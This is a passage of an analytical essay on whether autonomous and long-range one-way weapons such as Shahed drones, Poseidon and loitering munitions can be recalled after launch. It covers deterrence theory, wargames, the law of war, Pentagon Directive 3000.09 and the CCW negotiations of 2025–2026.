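Recall also lets leaders wait longer before making a final decision. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries and then cancelled them. The New York Times reported that aircraft were in the air but had fired nothing, and Trump said he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due. If he had used Shahed-type drones flying 1,000 kilometres without a communications link, they would have launched more than five hours before impact, and he could not have cancelled the strikes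 after that.

### Schelling on giving up control

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument that losing control can be an advantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explained that a threat often fails because the enemy doubts anyone would carry it out. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its threat to stand and fight becomes believable. A government can make its threat to retaliate more believable in the same way, by making retaliation automatic.

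But Schelling also observed that threats require assurances, because a threat works only if the enemy believes that giving in will prevent the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) applies this observation to autonomous weapons.

A simple model shows when giving up recall helps. Suppose the target country would lose *D* in an attack and *c* by conceding to the attacker's demand. The attack goes ahead with probability *q* if the target refuses, and the attacker stops it with probability *r* if the target concedes. The target's average loss is then *qD* if it refuses and *c* + (1 − *r*)*D* if it concedes, so it should concede only if *c* is less than (*q* + *r* − 1)*D*. In the table, *D* is 100 and *c* is 20.

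| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost of refusing | Better choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in flight that nobody can recall | 120 | 100 | Refuse |
| Bombers in flight, with a 50% chance that they attack | 20 | 50 | Concede |
| Bombers in flight, with a 10% chance that they attack | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Weapons on the ground that launch automatically after a refusal | 20 | 100 | Concede |

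Schelling's argument applies to the last row, where the attacker gives up control before launch and the target can still avoid the attack. Once weapons that nobody can recall are in the air, the target cannot prevent the damage by conceding. The attacker can still use them to warn of another salvo, but only the weapons that remain on the ground add to the pressure to concede. Bombers can be recalled, so the two sides have a chance to bargain after launch, but the target may also hope that the attacker is bluffing.

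Even before launch, a government will find it hard to prove to an enemy that its response is automatic, because it can't easily show what its software will do. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which works only if the other driver sees it.

The Soviet Union seems to have built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, for a different reason. According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter would have checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for contact with the military leadership. If it had detected explosions but no contact, it would have passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have been meant mainly to frighten the United States. The former officers said its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that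 retaliation would follow even if they died, so that they could wait when a warning was unclear. Their accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. If they are broadly right, giving up some control in advance can also reduce the pressure to strike first.

### Machines that react to each other

Much of the academic work on autonomous weapons and crises is about speed. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer set out the main argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). In their scenario, two countries in a severe crisis deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. Either swarm could destroy the other by firing first, so the software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. One swarm mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket motor and fires, the other fires back,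 and the countries are fighting before anyone has checked what the flash was.

Nobody can fully test such an encounter beforehand, because each side keeps its software secret from the other. Altmann and Sauer compare it to an encounter between programs that set prices. In 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One set its price slightly below its rival's and the other about 27% above, and each rule was sensible on its own. At an increase of about a quarter per round, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in just over 50 rounds. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic trading helped to drive share prices down within minutes. Circuit breakers then suspended some of the trading, but no authority can impose such a pause on two hostile armies.

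During the Cold War, people could stop a false alarm from escalating. American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, once because someone had loaded a training tape by accident. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles and hours to check a warning of bombers. Altmann and Sauer fear that the race for speed will remove this time. They also expect cheap swarms to make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, because the attacker risks few of its own people and the defender struggles to stop weapons that arrive from many directions. They accept that a runaway exchange would require autonomous weapons on both sides.

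In the talk *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which makes the same argument as his 2019 journal article, Horowitz separates the effect of faster operations from that of weaker human control. A government that fears losing a machine-speed war before it can respond has a reason to attack first. Weaker control creates a risk of accidents, but it also gives commanders a reason to hold back, since armed forces don't like weapons that might do something unexpected. A commentary published by RAND (2020) predicts that autonomous weapons will raise the risk of escalation between the United States and Russia, and raises the question of whether the military benefits are worth that risk.

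These arguments apply poorly to long-range one-way drones. A Shahed takes hours to arrive, so it doesn't force anyone to respond in a split second. Swarms can be dangerous in a crisis because they act too fast for people to supervise, but an abort command would be far too slow to stop two swarms that have already started shooting. Recall matters after the first exchange, when both governments may want to stop but still have slow weapons on the way that could arrive after they have made peace.

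Both dangers arise when autonomous vessels or aircraft search for nuclear missiles. Klare asks whether uncrewed ships tracking a missile submarine might provoke its captain into launching before they could sink it. He also suggests that Russia or China might launch land-based missiles if they detected a swarm. A country that could recall the searching craft could show that it wasn't about to attack, but without a link to them it could only say so. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* makes a similar point about crises in general, saying that a government would not have immediate control of such weapons but they would still affect how its opponent thinks.

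### Weapons that outlast a ceasefire

Leys describes a scenario in which the loss of recall directly undermines a ceasefire. A clash in the South China Sea leads to fighting between the United States and China, and each destroys many of the other's communication satellites. Before losing contact, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which can't receive the news, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they can't call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China ends the talks.

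The United States in this story intends to keep its promise but can't. The risk also grows with the number of weapons and the length of the talks. If five submersibles are at sea and each has a 5% chance of sinking a ship in any week, the chance that at least one does so during four weeks of talks is about 64%. The Japanese soldiers who kept fighting in the jungle after 1945 posed the same problem on a smaller scale, but Leys notes that, unlike an attack submarine, they were too weak to put the peace at risk.

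The United States in his scenario could have avoided much of this with a ten-day timer or a boundary around waters that Chinese ships would avoid after a ceasefire. It could also have warned China where the submersibles were, but that would have exposed them to attack.

Lack of control can sometimes make it easier to end a crisis. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia says the automatic targeting system may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check the claim, but the United States might welcome it as a reason not to attack Russia on Turkey's behalf. Leys concedes that the victim may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway. The excuse would also become less believable with repetition, because an enemy could describe every deliberate attack as a malfunction. India gave a similar explanation in 2022, and Pakistan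 questioned it but didn't retaliate.

In another scenario, the United States replaces its troops on the Korean border with armed robots. Robots can't reassure South Korea the way troops do, because American deaths would make it politically hard for a president to stay out of a war. Leys considers programming the robots to cut off contact with American commanders and strike if North Korean troops cross the border in large numbers. This would put Schelling's automatic threat into practice, but a computer fault or a large military exercise might trigger the strike.

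### Poseidon and nuclear weapons without crews

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, is an extreme case of the problem of slow weapons. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) reports his claim that on 28 October 2025 Russia launched one from a submarine and ran its nuclear power unit for the first time. Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* notes that few details have been independently confirmed.

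Russia has also built a submarine, the Khabarovsk, to carry Poseidon. The defence ministry announced the submarine's launch on 1 November 2025 (Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025)). In August 2026, Russian military bloggers reported that it had gone to sea for the first time, according to The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026).

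Poseidon's reported top speed is 70 knots, or about 130 km/h. At that speed it would take around 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. An intercontinental ballistic missile needs about half an hour. If Russia withdrew orders at a rate of one per 50 hours of flight, the chance that it would want to stop the weapon on the way would be about 1% for the missile, 56% for a Poseidon from the Denmark Strait and 68% for one from the Barents Sea. The rate is a guess, and in the middle of a nuclear war it could be far higher or close to zero.

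No public source establishes whether Russia can recall a Poseidon, its nuclear-armed torpedo, after launch. Extremely low frequency radio can reach a submerged vessel, but it carries only a few characters in several minutes, and receiving it requires a long antenna that a fast torpedo would struggle to tow. A stop order could be very short, so the low data rate alone wouldn't make recall impossible. If Russia can't recall the torpedo, it could spend two days negotiating an end to a war while the weapon was still heading for an American port.

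The delay matters much less if Russia launches Poseidon only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, when there may be nobody left to negotiate. The delay would be most dangerous if leaders launched Poseidon early in a crisis to make sure it was in place. Putin has described the warhead as massive, so the weapon is a poor choice for a limited strike. It can attack only coasts and ships.

Uncrewed nuclear bombers would raise a different problem from weapons that cannot be recalled. They could patrol and come home, but nobody on board could refuse a false order or take over after a fault. Without a crew to tire, they could stay up for days. The longest B-2 missions last about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A country that feared losing its bombers on the ground might feel safer with some always in the air, and it could use them for signalling as it uses crewed bombers now.

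American generals have shown little interest in the idea. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted a person on board the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. A country with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy in one attack could decide differently.

### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND wargame that explored some of these questions. Teams played countries in a future confrontation in East Asia and chose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. Some teams changed those settings to convey resolve, much as Schelling might have expected. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. But allies in the game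 didn't necessarily see replacing people with machines as a weaker commitment, which counts somewhat against the Korean scenario. The game was exploratory, so it can show how a crisis might go wrong but not how likely that is.

Lin-Greenberg's wargames come closer to an experiment. He gave groups of national-security professionals the same crisis, except that some groups lost a crewed plane and others a remotely piloted drone. The groups that lost a drone chose milder responses. Players were also more willing to send drones than crewed planes on risky missions. Drones might therefore lead to more incidents, each of which is less likely to grow into a war. Leys reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about a mid-air collision between Chinese and American drones. Trump's decision to cancel the strike in 2019 also fits this conclusion, since one of his reasons was that he thought killing about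 150 people was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

These results are about how a country reacts when it loses a machine. A stray one-way drone may kill people in the country where it lands, and their government could be as angry as if a pilot had dropped a bomb. The finding about restraint therefore may not apply to long-range attack drones.

Neither study varied whether players could recall their weapons. Researchers could test the effect of recall by offering every group a ceasefire while its drones were flying toward an enemy, letting only half the groups turn them back, and comparing how many ceasefires survived in each half. They would also need to test whether groups that could recall their drones launched them earlier or on weaker evidence, which might cancel out some of the benefit.

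### Why past restraint proves little

None of the stray missiles or drones described here, from Zagreb to Mian Channu, led to a war, even though none was recalled. This does not prove that governments can tell an accident from an attack or that recall hardly matters in a crisis.

Even a case with deaths gives this view some support. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early press reports blamed Russia. Poland and its allies waited for evidence, and within a day concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. Such missiles normally carry a device that destroys them after a miss, but the device on this one evidently failed.

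But a short run of good outcomes can't rule out a serious risk. If ten similar incidents all end peacefully, the chance of escalation in each could still be as high as 26%, because a risk of that size would produce ten peaceful endings about one time in 20. Even a small risk adds up when incidents are common. If each incident has a 1% chance of starting a war and five happen each year, the chance of at least one war in ten years is about 39%.

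The incidents also took place in conditions that favoured restraint. The BrahMos was unarmed, hit nothing important and arrived in a quiet period. Poland knew that Russia was attacking neighbouring Ukraine that night, which made a navigation error believable. The governments had hours or days to investigate before deciding how to respond.

India and Pakistan had much less time in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile heading for the Nur Khan base, near the capital, carried a nuclear warhead. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, calls the BrahMos nuclear-capable, but the Federation of American Scientists finds no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon. If an Indian crew had launched a BrahMos by accident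 that week, Pakistan would have had no reason to treat it differently from the missiles India was firing on purpose.

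## Must a weapon be stoppable under law and military policy?

In 1907, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed on rules for weapons that stay dangerous after people lose control of them. Russia and Japan had laid naval mines off the Chinese coast during their war of 1904–05, and many had come loose and drifted. China's delegation estimated that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians on fishing boats and coastal trading vessels.

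Hague Convention VIII, which is still in force, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed.

None of these rules requires that anyone be able to recall the weapon. The mine or torpedo must disarm itself after a set time or a particular event, so no signal has to reach it. The convention doesn't cover a torpedo that is still running toward a ship when the order to fire turns out to be wrong.

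The one-hour limit works because mines drift slowly. A loose mine drifting at 3 km/h travels three kilometres before it becomes harmless, while a Shahed-type drone flies about 180 kilometres in an hour. The convention doesn't apply to drones, but a drone rule with the same time limit would have to allow for their speed.

### Mines that switch themselves off

Land mines raised the same problem once aircraft, artillery and rockets could scatter them far from the troops who used them. The main rules are in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Under its original mine protocol, an army could scatter mines only if it accurately recorded where they were or fitted each one with a mechanism to neutralise it, either automatically or by remote control. The negotiators accepted remote control, which would have been a kind of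 recall, as an equal alternative to a timer.

Under a 1996 revision, no more than 10% of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need similar mechanisms "to the extent feasible", but the revision sets no figures for them. It also no longer accepts remote control as an alternative to these mechanisms.

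These rules don't cover a drone in flight, because the treaty defines a mine as a munition placed on or near a surface and set off by a person or vehicle. They offer a model for drones that miss or find nothing to attack, but a drone that reaches its coordinates on schedule, an hour after a ceasefire, would still comply with such a rule.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The general law of war comes closer to requiring recall. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that has already begun if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special legal protection, as hospitals do. They must also do so if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey haven't.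 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers a similar rule binding on every country as customary law.

The crew near Shaddadi complied with the article when they steered a weapon away from the motorcycle, but the article's requirements are less clear for people who have launched a weapon they can't steer.

On one reading, the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack implies an ability to stop the weapon. The duty is worded unconditionally, while other parts of the article require only what is "feasible". Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation, and a six-hour flight is part of the operation. If a country could escape the duty by leaving out a radio, the duty would be weakest for weapons with long flights, during which new information is most likely to arrive.

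On the other reading, the duty binds only people who can still act. It arises only when a problem with the attack becomes apparent to someone, and the law doesn't normally require the impossible. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel. Armed forces had used shells, torpedoes and ballistic missiles for decades before governments negotiated the article, and they kept using them afterwards. If the article had outlawed every weapon that can't be stopped once fired, governments would probably have objected at the time.

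The second reading is more convincing as an account of current law. It also explains cases where one person has the information and another has the controls. The CIA's late warning about civilians in Kabul came from people who couldn't steer the missile, and the duty could bind the crew only once the warning reached them.

Even on this reading, commanders can't use such weapons anywhere they like, because Article 57 also requires them to take all feasible precautions when choosing a weapon to minimise harm to civilians. If a commander has two drones that would be equally effective against a bridge with civilian traffic, and only one has a working stop receiver, he would find it hard to justify sending the other. If none of his drones has a receiver, he may have to attack at 3 a.m., when a bus is unlikely to be crossing, or call off the attack. He also has to judge the harm expected at the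 time of impact, so if the drone has a long flight and can't be recalled, he must predict traffic hours ahead.

Some lawyers want a stricter standard for weapons that choose their own targets. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by Elliot Winter of Newcastle University, cites a survey of proposals ranging from an ability to cancel, suspend and modify attacks to direct human control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of this range, partly because AI can reproduce racial and gender biases in its training data. His standard would rule out any autonomous weapon that keeps operating after its link fails, though that ability is one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons.

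Article 57(2)(b) doesn't cover withdrawn orders or ceasefires, because a barracks is still a military target after an order is withdrawn or a ceasefire begins. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, fighting stops as soon as the troops receive notice of an armistice, or on a date the two sides fix. Negotiators can choose a date that allows for weapons already in the air. If the slowest drones take 14 hours to arrive, a ceasefire that begins 15 hours after signing gives both sides time to stop launching and let the last drones come down. But those drones can still kill people after the two governments have agreed to stop fighting.

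### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons classifies them by who selects the target, but it also sets requirements for how an attack ends. The most relevant one covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

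A weapon needs a link to request input but not to end an engagement, so a searching munition that disarms itself when its time runs out complies even though nobody can recall it. The requirement applies only when a weapon can't keep to its limits. If a bus drives onto a bridge while a drone is on course and on schedule, this clause does not require the drone to stop or request input.

The directive also includes the department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI capabilities so that deployed systems can be disengaged or deactivated if they show unintended behaviour. It doesn't specify whether a person or the system itself must do this, so a drone without a stop receiver might comply if its own software could detect a fault and abort. A strict reading could still require a receiver on every AI-guided drone.

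The principle covers only AI capabilities, so it may not apply to a basic one-way drone that flies to coordinates by satellite navigation. It also addresses misbehaviour, whereas a drone that carries out a cancelled attack is behaving as its designers intended.

### Which weapons need senior review?

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research under secretary before development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

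Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised systems are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones by engaging equipment such as incoming missiles. The last exemption is for systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include jamming.

| Weapon and use | Can people stop it after launch or activation? | Senior review |
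|---|---|---|
| One-way drone without a link, sent to coordinates an operator chose | No | Not required |
| Homing missile fired at a frigate the crew chose | No | Not required |
| Aegis in automatic mode, defending its own ship against missiles | Yes | Not required |
| Attack drone that selects its own targets while an operator supervises | Yes | Required |
| Loitering munition like Harpy, with no link | No | Required |

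For attack weapons, whether the requirement applies depends on who selects the target, and adding a way to stop the weapon doesn't remove the requirement. Supervision matters only for the defensive exemptions.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The rule on ending engagements, the testing requirements and the duty to conduct a legal review would still apply, because they come from other parts of the directive. But the officials who normally check compliance would not do so, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

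### Gubrud's criticism

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, the physicist Mark Gubrud, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, criticised the exemption of semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. His main example was the LRASM, a long-range American anti-ship missile then in development that can find and identify a ship with its own sensors. He argued that such a missile already does much of what an autonomous weapon does, yet is exempt because an operator has nominated its target. On this view, armed forces can develop most of the technology for autonomous weapons while calling it semi-autonomous, then remove the remaining human choice.

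The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has limits. These weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A weapon with any autonomous mode loses the exemption, and commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon so that it selects its own targets. A practical argument for the exemption is that, without it, three senior officials would have to review every homing missile and would spend much of their time on types of weapon that armed forces have used since the 1940s.

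These safeguards address Gubrud's objection only if the department applies them strictly, which outsiders can't check. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear, as the scattered tank formation showed.

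Gubrud was mainly concerned with target selection, but his criticism applies at least as strongly to recall. A one-way drone could fly for many hours to a fixed target even if senior officials had never considered whether it needs a receiver for stop commands.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, CSIS reports. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would limit the risk if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

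The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no revised directive appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers should learn of a new version even if the public doesn't. Until one is published, the public can't know whether the Pentagon has kept the rule on ending engagements.

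Just Security wanted the update to clarify how tightly an operator must define a target group and how the definitions apply to AI agents that plan attacks. Neither change would settle whether people must be able to recall a weapon. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval doesn't make them law.

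### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its *joint targeting doctrine*, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, but did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June in a report that NDTV republished. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

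Monitoring would allow recall while the link works, but complete autonomy might not allow it at all. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The Aegis and Patriot systems have been able to select and strike targets in automatic mode for decades, so the claim about AI holds only if their software doesn't count as AI. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't necessarily make a weapon stoppable, because a human could decide to launch a cruise missile that nobody can recall.

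### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo, dated 30 November, that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a candidate for commander. The command is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

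The project's leaders describe the command's mission as quickly building large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange". A stop receiver adds to the cost of each drone, so a command that officials judge by price and quantity may be tempted to leave it out. The command could instead set one standard for a cheap receiver that every service would use. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention recall.

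The command would need legislation to become a full combatant command. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Directive 3000.09 applies to all combatant commands, but its detailed design and testing duties fall on the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If the new command also gets the power to buy weapons, the Pentagon should give it those duties too.

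### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict, and restricts all others. In joint appeals with the UN secretary-general, it has also asked for human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation", according to JURIST.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only because of how someone uses them. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

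This limit would reduce the need for recall because a target's status would be less likely to change before the weapon arrives. A warship, for example, will almost certainly still be a warship after a six-hour flight. But civilians can still come near a tank, its crew can surrender, and a ceasefire can take effect. Harpy could comply with the limit if it attacked only military radars, even though nobody can recall it.

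### The UN expert group's text

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the CCW, the treaty that contains the mine rules. A group of governmental experts spent the last three years drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Its drafts use the term *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, or LAWS.

A December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) came close to addressing recall. Under one clause, states would ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a timer alone would be enough, as it was under the 1980 mine protocol. The draft would also have limited the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon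 could make by itself.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria didn't list the deletions, and it is unclear whether the deactivation clause survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

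The group's description of LAWS also depends on target selection. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted its report that a weapon's capability matters, regardless of what its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that picks targets from a general class, but the chair treated cases differently when planners had themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. A missile or one-way drone that can attack only what its operators chose therefore seems to fall outside the description, however long it flies without recall.

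Under American policy, Anduril's Altius drone can count as semi-autonomous in US use because an operator approves each attack. The chair's test is based on capability, so the drone would probably still be a lethal autonomous weapon system if its software can select and attack targets without that approval.

Turkey joined the consensus but declared that references to control and human judgement neither create a new legal standard nor require constant direct human control throughout a weapon's use. Other governments don't have to accept this interpretation, but it shows that a state can endorse human control and still keep weapons that nobody can recall.

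### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal.

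The members instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

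In September, Russia welcomed the expert group's report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and it wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said Russia's objections to procedural rules led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in November. Britain and China wanted the next stage to proceed by consensus or with broad support, and neither called for a binding treaty at the September meeting. Ukraine relies heavily on long-range drones, but it was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

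The existing law of war still applies to these weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The conference put off specific prohibitions and limits. If the experts revive the deactivation clause, replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both a way for people to stop the weapon and an automatic backup. States whose weapons must work under heavy jamming would probably resist that change.

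Supporters of a treaty could try to bypass the objectors. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, points to Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members, at least 65, to convene a negotiating conference. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an objector might still be able to block the result.

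The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with land mines after many found the 1996 revision of its mine rules too weak. The resulting 1997 Ottawa treaty banned anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include a strict rule on deactivation, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the largest military powers would probably stay out.
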